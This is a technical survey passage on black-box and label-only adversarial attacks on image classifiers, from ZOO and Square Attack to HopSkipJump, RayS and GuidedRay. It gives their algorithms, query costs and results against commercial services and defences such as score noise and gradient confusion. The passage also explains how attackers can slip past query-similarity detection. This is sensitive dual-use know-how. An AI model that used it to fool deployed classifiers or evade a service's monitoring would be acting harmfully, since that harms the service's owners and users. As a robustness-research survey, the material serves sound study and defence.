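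The next table compares the Adam version of ZOO with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacks on the small networks needed none of the three measures, and the untargeted ImageNet attack used only the 32 × 32 space.

| Attack | ZOO success | ZOO mean L2 | White-box success | White-box mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 1.50 | 100% | 1.48 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 1.99 | 100% | 2.01 |
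| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 88.9% | 1.20 | 100% | 0.37 |

On the small datasets, ZOO came very close to the white-box attack and did far better than transfer from a substitute trained on the target model's answers. Carlini–Wagner examples made on such a substitute reached their target class in 26.7% of attempts on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10.

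These results took many queries. ZOO updates 128 entries per iteration, which takes 256 queries. On CIFAR-10, it could run up to 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of the constant c, or 2.3 million queries per image, though it often stopped earlier. On ImageNet, it was limited to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, which took about 20 minutes per image.

Chen and colleagues tried one targeted attack on ImageNet, aiming to have a bagel classified as a grand piano. They chose an image on which the untargeted attack had failed. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries, and the final perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.4. The attack failed without hierarchical refinement and took about 2,200 more iterations without importance sampling. A test on a single image can't show how much these two techniques help in general.

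*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) reduced ZOO's average query count by at least 93% on all three datasets. One of its changes was to search in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them.

### Random directions: NES and SPSA

An attacker can also change every entry at once. If u is a random direction, the difference between the losses at x + σu and x − σu is roughly 2σ(g · u), which shows how far u points along the gradient g. Multiplying this number by u gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient. When the entries of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise averages out and the mean of (g · u)u is exactly g. With n random directions, the estimate is

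ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where F is the loss or the probability that the attacker wants to change. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew the directions from a normal distribution, following a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). They then ran PGD with the estimate in place of the true gradient.

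This suits the L∞ norm because an L∞ attacker can move every entry by the full budget. Suppose the loss is linear in 3,072 inputs, all the slopes have the same size, and the attacker has 100 queries. Testing one entry at a time gives 50 exact slopes, and a step on those entries raises the loss by 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of the maximum possible. Using the same queries to test 50 random directions gives a rough estimate of every slope, with about 55% of the signs right. Moving all the entries according to those signs raises the loss by 10% of the maximum.

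Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and an L∞ budget of 0.05, about three times the usual 4/255. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that it used two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. Part of this reduction comes from solving an easier problem, since NES stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example within the budget, while ZOO keeps searching for a smaller perturbation.

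Many services return scores for only a few top classes, so the attacker cannot at first see the score of a low-scoring target class. In this case, the attack starts from a picture of the target class. It alternates between moving the picture closer to the original image, while keeping the target in the returned list, and using NES to raise the target's score. When the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also used it for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels with scores that were not probabilities.

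Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses nearly the same formula, but every entry of u is +1 or −1. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used it to test defences that hide their gradients. One of these saves each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and the rounding gives backpropagation no useful slope. SPSA compares images far enough apart for some of the rounded values to change. It reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at a budget of 2/255, compared with 15% for transferred images.

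SPSA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10% against PixelDefend, a defence that moves images towards more probable ones. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% with a gradient approximation. Methods designed for attackers who see only the model's scores are therefore also useful to evaluators with full access.

### What an attacker can assume about the gradient

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) asked how accurate a gradient estimate has to be. They kept the true gradient signs for a random 20% of the entries and set the rest at random, so about 60% of the signs were correct. A single FGSM step with these signs and a budget of 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

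They also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the gradient could be any vector. Attacking with fewer queries therefore required knowing something about real gradients, and they found two regularities. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The gradient also tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels, so averaging it over square tiles keeps much of its direction. With tiles of 10 × 10 pixels, an attacker has a hundredth as many values to estimate.

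Their attack takes its name from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the action chosen. It keeps a running guess v at the gradient and improves it as follows:

1. Choose a random direction u and form two alternative guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Move the image very slightly along each guess and query the model to see which raises the loss more.
3. Shift v towards the better guess, by an amount that depends on the difference.
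4. Move the image one step along v, and keep v as the starting guess for the next round.

Keeping v uses the similarity over time, and storing it as tiles uses the similarity between neighbours. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | L∞ queries | L∞ failures | L2 queries | L2 failures |
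|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, time only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, time and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

In L∞, the time-only version appears to need more queries than NES because it also succeeds on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the time-only version averaged 1,214 queries and the full bandit attack averaged 703.

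### SimBA: try it and see

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped gradient estimation. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another direction. The method can be written in fewer than 20 lines of code and uses about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

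All directions in the set have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and SimBA uses each only once. So by Pythagoras' theorem, T steps of size ε give a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most √T · ε.

The simplest set changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. The other set Guo and colleagues tested consists of smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. In a test on one ImageNet picture, adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the wave patterns and 73% of the single-pixel changes.

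An untargeted ImageNet attack took a median of 944 queries when it changed pixels and 582 when it added wave patterns. For randomly chosen target classes, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854. Within 60,000 queries, the pixel version succeeded on every image, but the wave version failed on about 2.5%. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, 582 queries would have cost about 87 cents.

Guo and colleagues used steps of 0.2, and 582 queries correspond to about 400 updates. The perturbation's L2 norm could therefore reach about 4, which is above the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0.

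*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) looked for a better set of directions by extracting the main patterns from other networks' gradients. These patterns worked much better than pixels but no better than the DCT's wave patterns, which suggests that the DCT is close to the best possible fixed set. The paper's own attack instead takes its directions from surrogate networks' gradients at the image under attack.

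### Searching over signs

For a linear loss, the best L∞ perturbation changes every entry by either +ε or −ε, as in FGSM, so the attacker only needs to find each entry's sign. Several attacks search for these signs directly, including one that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly published in 2020. These attacks divide the image into a coarse grid, switch one block at a time between +ε and −ε, and keep the switches that improve the loss. They then repeat the search on a finer grid. Since the loss's slopes at neighbouring pixels tend to have the same sign, starting with large blocks finds many signs in a few queries.

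### The one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced in 2017, changes a single pixel to any colour, so its L0 budget is one pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take any of 256³ colours. That makes about 17 billion possible changes, far too many to try.

The attack searches among them by differential evolution. It starts with a population of random candidates, each described by five numbers: the pixel's row and column and its red, green and blue values. To produce a new candidate, it computes a + F(b − c), where a, b and c are three existing candidates and F is a fixed factor such as 0.5. The new candidate replaces an old one if it results in a lower probability for the correct class, or a higher one for the target class. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out, and they shrink as the candidates gather around good solutions.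 The search needs no gradient, which would be a poor guide anyway because one pixel has to change a great deal.

Later L0 attacks change more pixels but choose from fewer options. BruSLeAttack, from 2024, starts with a fixed synthetic image and chooses only which pixels to copy from it, using the results of earlier queries to guess which ones matter.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, combined the search over signs with SimBA's rule of keeping any change that helps. They pointed out that each SimBA step uses only a small part of the L2 budget, and that SimBA can't undo a bad step because every later direction is at right angles to it. Square Attack uses nearly the whole budget from the start and can overwrite any part of the perturbation later.

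The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length set by a schedule.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and give the whole square that change from the original image, replacing what was there.
4. Clip the image to the valid range and query the model.
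5. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk. Otherwise restore the previous image.
6. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each attempt uses one query. Convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to the stripes, so the predicted class of some images changes before the search begins.

The schedule starts with squares that cover a share p of the image, and this starting value is the attack's only free parameter. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If p starts at 5% on a 224 × 224 image, the squares are 50 pixels wide at first, 18 after 200 queries and 3 at the end. Large squares make quick progress early. Once most of the perturbation is good, a large square would probably spoil more than it improves, but smaller ones can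 still correct details.

#### Why squares?

A convolutional network's first layer slides filters over the image, each computing a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window, such as 3 × 3. A window of that size can contain all nine pixels an attacker changes if they form a square, but at most one if they are far apart. When a filter's weights all have the same sign, the nine changes add up. An edge filter's weights cancel over a uniform area, so it responds along the border of the square instead.

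Giving a whole square the same sign also makes use of the similarity between neighbouring slopes, as the bandit attack does. If most slopes in a region are positive, raising all its pixels has a large effect, whereas the effects of changes with random signs would mostly cancel out. This argument doesn't depend on convolution, which may be why the attack also works on vision transformers.

The L2 version must account for the rest of the image when it changes one region, because the limit applies to the norm of the whole perturbation. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed norm to add a pattern to the other. The pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. The total L2 norm stays at the limit.

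Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search of this kind approaches a point with zero gradient when the loss is smooth and there is no norm limit. One condition of the proof does not hold directly for their squares, so the evidence for the attack comes mainly from experiments.

#### Query counts

On three ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's sign attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 1,000 queries and perturbation budgets of 0.05 in L∞ and 1.0 in L2, both larger than usual.

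| Attack | Norm | Success | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | L∞ | 98.0% | 186 |
| Sign | L∞ | 99.0% | 230 |
| Square | L∞ | 99.4% | 112 |
| Bandit | L2 | 82.7% | 546 |
| Square | L2 | 87.8% | 466 |

The gap is wider on ImageNet. With the same L∞ budget and query limit, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images with an average of 134 queries, while the bandit attack fooled it on 87.1% with an average of 252. On a vision transformer, the success rates were 97.9% for Square Attack and 76.5% for the bandit attack.

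Square Attack never uses a gradient, so it can expose weaknesses in defences that make gradients misleading. It became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

### Watching for similar queries

The owner of a model can make score attacks harder without changing the model, by controlling access to it. The simplest way is to charge for queries or limit the number per user, but an attack that needs only 100 or 200 queries may stay below any limit that ordinary customers would accept.

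A service can also detect an attack by comparing the queries it receives. Nearly all the images that a norm-bounded attack sends lie in or very close to one norm ball, so they are near-copies of each other. The service can store a short fingerprint of every query and block a user who sends many similar ones. The attacker can try to evade this by spreading the queries over several accounts, or by cropping, rotating or recolouring each image so that the fingerprint changes but the class does not. Altering the images also disturbs the scores, so the attack needs more queries. The service also risks blocking honest users who send near-copies, such as successive frames of a video.

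### Adding noise to the scores

Score attacks depend on small differences between two answers, which a little randomness can hide. If a change lowers the loss by 0.01 but the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every answer, the attacker has to average 200 queries of each image to bring the noise in the difference down to 0.01. Rounding the scores has a similar effect. If a service reports probabilities to two decimal places, ZOO's tiny changes to the image will usually leave them the same.

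An attack that makes larger changes to the image produces larger differences in the model's scores, so noise hinders it less. Javeri and colleagues' results for input noise are consistent with this explanation. The noise reduced the bandit attack's L∞ success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.0% to 41.5%, but reduced that of Square Attack, which makes larger changes, only from 99.4% to 80.5%.

Other defences add noise to the logits or multiply them by a random positive factor, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. AAA, a defence from 2022, adjusts the logits without randomness so that the loss an attacker sees stays close to the true loss overall but slopes the wrong way over short stretches. An attacker who takes small steps then moves away from the decision boundary.

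### The gradient confusion defence

Javeri and colleagues' own defence also returns altered probabilities, computed so that the gradient an attacker would infer points as far as possible from the true one. For every query, the defence computes how each logit responds to each pixel, calculates which change to the scores would mislead the attacker most, and solves a small optimisation problem to find probabilities that produce a change close to that one. It limits the total change to the probabilities, always keeps the predicted label, and adds about 15% to the running time.

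The table gives attack success rates on the same CIFAR-10 network, again with at most 1,000 queries.

| Defence | Bandit L∞ | Sign L∞ | Square L∞ | Square L2 | BruSLe L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 41.5% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 82.9% |
| Logit noise | 47.7% | 38.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| Random scaling of logits | 25.1% | 21.1% | 47.3% | 12.8% | 51.8% |
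| AAA | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% | 9.8% | 66.8% |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.2% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion was the strongest defence in every column but one. Results on a vision transformer were more mixed, and AAA did better against Square Attack in L∞ (26.7% versus 33.8%) and the sign attack (15.1% versus 21.4%).

The defence leaves accuracy unchanged but alters the model's probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, about twice as much as for AAA. This is equivalent to moving 29% of the total probability from some classes to others, a serious distortion for anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

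The defence also doesn't remove adversarial examples, because it doesn't move the decision boundary. Square Attack's successful L∞ attacks on the defended CIFAR-10 network took only 11 queries on average. Many of these images probably changed class under the initial stripes or the first few squares, before misleading scores could misdirect the search.

Javeri and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish their claim that the defence provably slows attacks that estimate gradients. It gives an upper limit on the size of the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, and loosening that limit doesn't prove that the attack gets slower. A second theorem gives a lower limit on how often random search misjudges a step. For very small steps, this limit is the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180°. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged about 25°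 to 28°, so at least 14% to 16% of such steps would be misjudged. An attacker who followed a gradient 27° off course would still make 89% of the progress per step (cos 27° ≈ 0.89), so the angle alone seems too small to explain such a large fall in success rates.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averages ten answers to each query, and the other reverses direction when it stops making progress. The better of the two succeeded 40.5% of the time against AAA, 36.2% against random scaling and 30.1% against gradient confusion. But neither attack was designed for gradient confusion. Averaging doesn't help against a defence without randomness, because every repeat returns the same answer. If the tests used the L∞ norm, both versions did worse against gradient confusion than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8% of the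 time. Neither is therefore the test that Athalye and colleagues recommended, which is an attack built with full knowledge of the defence. One obvious candidate would use only the predicted label, which gradient confusion never changes.

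## From 2017: attacks that use only the predicted label

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, which a service has to return even if it hides, rounds or distorts its scores. A defence that alters the scores but keeps the label therefore has no effect on the attack. However, the attacker learns very little from each query.

### Why most queries reveal nothing

ZOO and NES estimate gradients by subtracting a model's outputs on nearly identical images. When the output is only a label, these images usually get the same one, so the estimate is zero.

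Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the logit-margin loss becomes a step function if the attacker computes it from the predicted label instead of the logits. The loss is flat except for a jump at the decision boundary. A small change to the image can alter the label only near that boundary.

Most decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it is from the original. They find the decision boundary and then move along it towards the original. They are minimum-norm attacks. The attacker can stop at any time and still have a misclassified image, and more queries only bring that image closer to the original.

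### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on large networks. An untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one from any picture of the target class. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a small step in a random direction. Its length is a set fraction of the current distance to the original.
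2. Adjust the result so that its distance from the original is the same as before. The image has now moved sideways, along a sphere around the original.
3. Take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it. Otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack tunes both step sizes by how often the steps succeed. Near a flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should end on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over that distance, and the attack shortens the sideways step. If half or more do, the attack lengthens the step. It adjusts the inward step in the same way, and stops when that step has shrunk almost to zero.

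Brendel and colleagues report the median squared change per entry. The table converts their untargeted results to L2 norms.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The Boundary Attack roughly matched attacks that use exact gradients, even though it used only predicted labels. The comparison probably understated the strength of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which ran with default settings and did worse than DeepFool on both colour datasets. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, it easily beat DeepFool.

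The Boundary Attack made an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack made 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool made 44 passes in total. The Boundary Attack uses many of its queries for small improvements near the end. In one targeted example, it started from a picture of a dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the model still classified the image as a dalmatian.

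Defensive distillation did not stop the attack, because it hides the gradient but not the predicted label. The median L2 distance rose from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call these distances fairly similar. The CIFAR-10 increase is about 50%, but 0.20 is still well within the usual budget of 0.5.

They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 8 to 25 brightness levels, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

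### HopSkipJump

When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, it has spent a query and keeps nothing from it. But the rejection does contain information, namely that this direction leads back to the correct class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each round has three steps:

1. Search by bisection along the line from the current misclassified image to the original, and stop at a point x′ just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
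2. Query B random points very close to x′ and estimate the normal from their labels.
3. Step from x′ along the estimated normal, further into the misclassified region. In round t, the first step tried is the distance to the original divided by √t. If the model classifies the result correctly, halve the step and try again.

The estimate in the second step is

n̂ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + r·u_b) · u_b

Here each u_b is a random vector of length 1 and r is a very small distance. The function φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if it doesn't, so the estimate adds the directions that lead to misclassification and subtracts the others. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a smooth model and a point exactly on the boundary, the estimate's average direction approaches the true normal as r shrinks. Because x′ lies slightly to one side of the boundary, one value of φ may be more common than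 the other, so the attack subtracts the mean of φ from each value to reduce the noise. B starts at 100 and grows with √t.

#### One round in two dimensions

Suppose an attacker changes two pixel values by a and b brightness levels, and the model misclassifies the image when a + 2b is at least 10. The closest misclassified point to the original image is (2, 4), at a distance of 4.47. The attacker doesn't know this and starts from (12, 0).

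Bisection tries (6, 0), which the model classifies correctly, then (9, 0), also correct, then (10.5, 0), misclassified, and closes in on (10, 0). The distance is now 10. Suppose the attacker then probes four directions:

| Direction u | Misclassified? | Contribution φ·u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | yes | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | no | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | no | (−0.6, 0.8) |

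The contributions add up to (1.4, 1.8), which points along (0.61, 0.79), about 11° from the true normal of (0.45, 0.89). A step of length 10 along the estimate leads to (16.1, 7.9). A second bisection, along the line from there to the original, ends at about (5.1, 2.5). One round has reduced the distance from 10 to 5.6.

On real images the estimate is much worse. For an image with 3,072 entries, a single random direction, given the right sign, has an average cosine of only 0.014 with the normal. Averaging 100 of them raises the cosine tenfold, to about 0.14. The estimate is still about 82° off, but the attack repeats it many times.

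On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach 0.27. Targeted attacks on ImageNet were much harder, with a median distance of 11 after 20,000 queries, nearly four times the usual L2 budget.

### Distance along a direction: OPT and Sign-OPT

In 2018, Cheng, Le and colleagues had introduced another way to avoid the step function, the OPT attack. It searches for a direction θ instead of an image, and minimises g(θ), the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along θ. A small change in θ usually changes this distance only slightly, so g has slopes even though the label doesn't. In the two-pixel example, g is 10 along (1, 0) and 4.5 along (0.6, 0.8).

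To measure g, the attacker moves outwards until the label changes, then locates the boundary by bisection. OPT estimates the gradient of g from random directions, as NES does with scores, using 20 per step. The method also works on models without gradients. Cheng and colleagues used it to fool gradient-boosted decision trees with imperceptible changes, within 30,000 queries.

Each value of g takes tens of queries, but *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) needs only one query to check whether a new direction is better. The attacker tests the point in the new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies it, the boundary is closer in that direction. In the example, the old direction (1, 0) has distance 10. Tilting it to (1, 0.1) gives the point (9.95, 0.995), where a + 2b is 11.9, which is above 10, so the tilt helps. Tilting it the other way gives 8.0, which doesn't help.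 Sign-OPT adds up 200 random tilts, reversing those that fail the test, and moves the direction towards the sum.

The table compares L2 distances for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The left half comes from the HopSkipJump paper and the right half from the Sign-OPT paper.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 queries | 30,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 209.6 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
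| OPT | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 83.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| Sign-OPT | – | – | – | 23.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Both newer attacks improve greatly on the older ones, but the two halves disagree about the Boundary Attack, which reached a distance of 2.7 after 20,000 queries in one test and only 17.4 after 30,000 in the other. The starting image may explain part of this difference. Chen and colleagues blended the original with just enough noise to change the label, which gives a much closer start than pure noise. The left half also shows medians, while the figures in the Sign-OPT table are labeled as averages (though the paper's text describes the 3.0 as a median). In the Sign-OPT paper's own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT performed about equally, with HopSkipJump slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ending closer.

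*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) proposes a way to make the search over directions converge faster.

### RayS: a search over signs

All these attacks were designed mainly for L2. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced one for L∞. Like the score-based sign attacks, it considers only the sign of each entry's change, and it searches for the pattern of signs that fools the model at the smallest radius.

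RayS starts with every sign positive. It flips the signs in one block of the image and queries the model once at the smallest radius found so far. If the model classifies that image correctly, the flip is no improvement, and RayS drops it without measuring its radius. If the model misclassifies it, RayS bisects to find the smaller radius. It begins with large blocks and halves them after each pass. The attack estimates no gradient and has no step size to tune.

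With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, with a median of 296 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. The HopSkipJump figure is hard to reconcile with that attack's own paper, which reports a median L∞ distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of those attacks must have come within 0.05. That paper's test used only 100 images from ten classes, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, RayS and HopSkipJump succeeded almost equally often, with medians of 344 and 714 queries respectively.

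Chen and Gu also ran RayS on five defended CIFAR-10 models, with up to 40,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy. Both PGD attacks took 100 steps.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit margin | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
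| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

PGD has access to the whole model, so it should always beat RayS, which uses only the predicted label. It does on the first two defences, but RayS does far better on the other three, which had claimed better robustness. Athalye and colleagues listed such a result as a warning sign of hidden gradients. Chen and Gu suggest that the losses PGD uses are unreliable for images that are not yet adversarial, so PGD searches in the wrong direction. RayS instead compares distances to the decision boundary, where a shorter distance is always better.

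*ADBA* (2024) is designed to compare directions with even fewer queries. It tests two directions at the same approximate boundary distance instead of measuring the exact distance for either. If only one of the two points fools the model, its direction is better. The paper sets the test distance at the median of the distribution of boundary distances, where the test is most likely to tell the two directions apart.

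### Flat boundaries and curved paths

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies on the finding that decision boundaries are nearly flat close to natural images. It estimates the boundary's normal from random probes, much as HopSkipJump does, then searches for the boundary from the original image along that normal. This amounts to DeepFool's projection onto a hyperplane, but with an estimated gradient. In the two-pixel example, a search along the estimated normal (0.61, 0.79) reaches the boundary at a distance of 4.56, compared with 5.6 for HopSkipJump and a true minimum of 4.47.

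GeoDA depends more on a good estimate of the boundary's normal than HopSkipJump does, because HopSkipJump only adjusts its previous direction. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along any direction is the minimum distance divided by the cosine of that direction's angle to the normal, so a cosine of 0.14 would give about seven times the minimum. GeoDA improves its estimates by drawing the probes from low-frequency wave patterns, which leaves fewer dimensions to explore. If the attacker has a surrogate model, GeoDA can also favour the surrogate's gradient. Rahmati and colleagues proved that the L2 version converges to the smallest perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded.

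Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, objected that attacks make no progress while they estimate a normal. A plot of distance against queries shows long plateaus. SurFree spends no queries on the normal and tries many directions instead. Let D be the current distance, u the direction from the original x to the current boundary point, and v a random direction at right angles to u. SurFree looks for misclassified images among the points

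z(θ) = x + D cos θ · (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

These points form a circle that passes through both the original and the current boundary point. At angle θ, the distance to the original is D cos θ, so a larger angle gives a point closer to the original. SurFree tries a few positive and negative angles, largest first, and bisects once it finds one that gives an adversarial image. If none does, it draws another v.

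The circle is the right path for a flat boundary because it always contains the nearest boundary point in the plane of u and v. The lines from that point to the original and to the current point meet at a right angle, and by Thales' theorem all such points lie on a circle whose diameter joins the original and the current point. In the example, an angle of 45° gives (5, 5), which the model misclassifies, and 70° gives about (1.2, 3.2), which it classifies correctly. Bisection ends at 63.4°, which gives the nearest boundary point, (2, 4). With thousands of dimensions, each random plane gives only a small improvement, but trying one takes only a few queries. Maho and colleagues report that SurFree reduces distances faster than HopSkipJump and GeoDA over the first few hundred to a thousand queries, and stays competitive after that.

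They also point out that most of these ideas are older than adversarial examples in deep learning. Starting in 1997, researchers tried to remove hidden watermarks from pictures by querying a detector that answered only yes or no. These researchers already used bisection to reach the detector's decision boundary, estimated gradients there and searched in fewer dimensions.

Two later attacks build on the same geometry. Triangle Attack draws a triangle with the original and two successive adversarial images as its corners, and chooses its angles so that the new adversarial image is closer to the original than the previous one. CGBA follows a semicircle like SurFree's, but uses an estimated normal to choose the plane. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage over GeoDA's straight line in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. If the boundary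 is sharply curved, a line from the original along the estimated normal may miss the misclassified region. The semicircle must cross the boundary because it runs from a misclassified image to a correctly classified one.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

Khine and colleagues' attack, LGC, runs CGBA's search on the compressed code that an autoencoder makes from the image. Rebuilding a picture from its code loses detail, so an earlier attack that returned the rebuilt picture produced blurry results. LGC instead rebuilds pictures from both the altered code and the original code and adds the difference between them to the original image, so the compression errors largely cancel.

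After 5,000 queries, LGC's images scored above 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of similarity on which identical pictures score 1. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, its perturbations were a sixth of the size of those from the best earlier attacks. One autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and faces. The search shortens the change to the code, however, and not directly a pixel norm. (Other latent-space attacks drop the norm entirely.)

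Khine and colleagues also argue that taking differences doubles the number of dimensions the attack can search, from k to 2k. But their theorem shows only that the differences between any two rebuilt pictures have at most 2k dimensions. For a given image, one of the two pictures is always the same, so the available perturbations still have at most k dimensions. The cancelling of errors explains the results more convincingly.

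Targeted attacks are harder to start. RayS can begin with almost any pattern of signs when any wrong class counts as success, but few patterns lead to one particular class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how few in *GuidedRay* by taking the signs of the difference between the original and another picture, moving along that pattern, and checking whether the model ever predicted the target class.

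| Dataset | Signs from a picture of another class | Signs from a picture of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A target-class picture helps most on ImageNet, but nine in ten patterns still fail. If the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Similar patterns tend to fail together, so GuidedRay varies its pictures by adding noise, mixing them or using several, and checks each pattern with one query. Once a pattern works, GuidedRay switches to RayS's search. GuidedRay had the highest success rate of the six attacks tested on all three datasets, at limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries.

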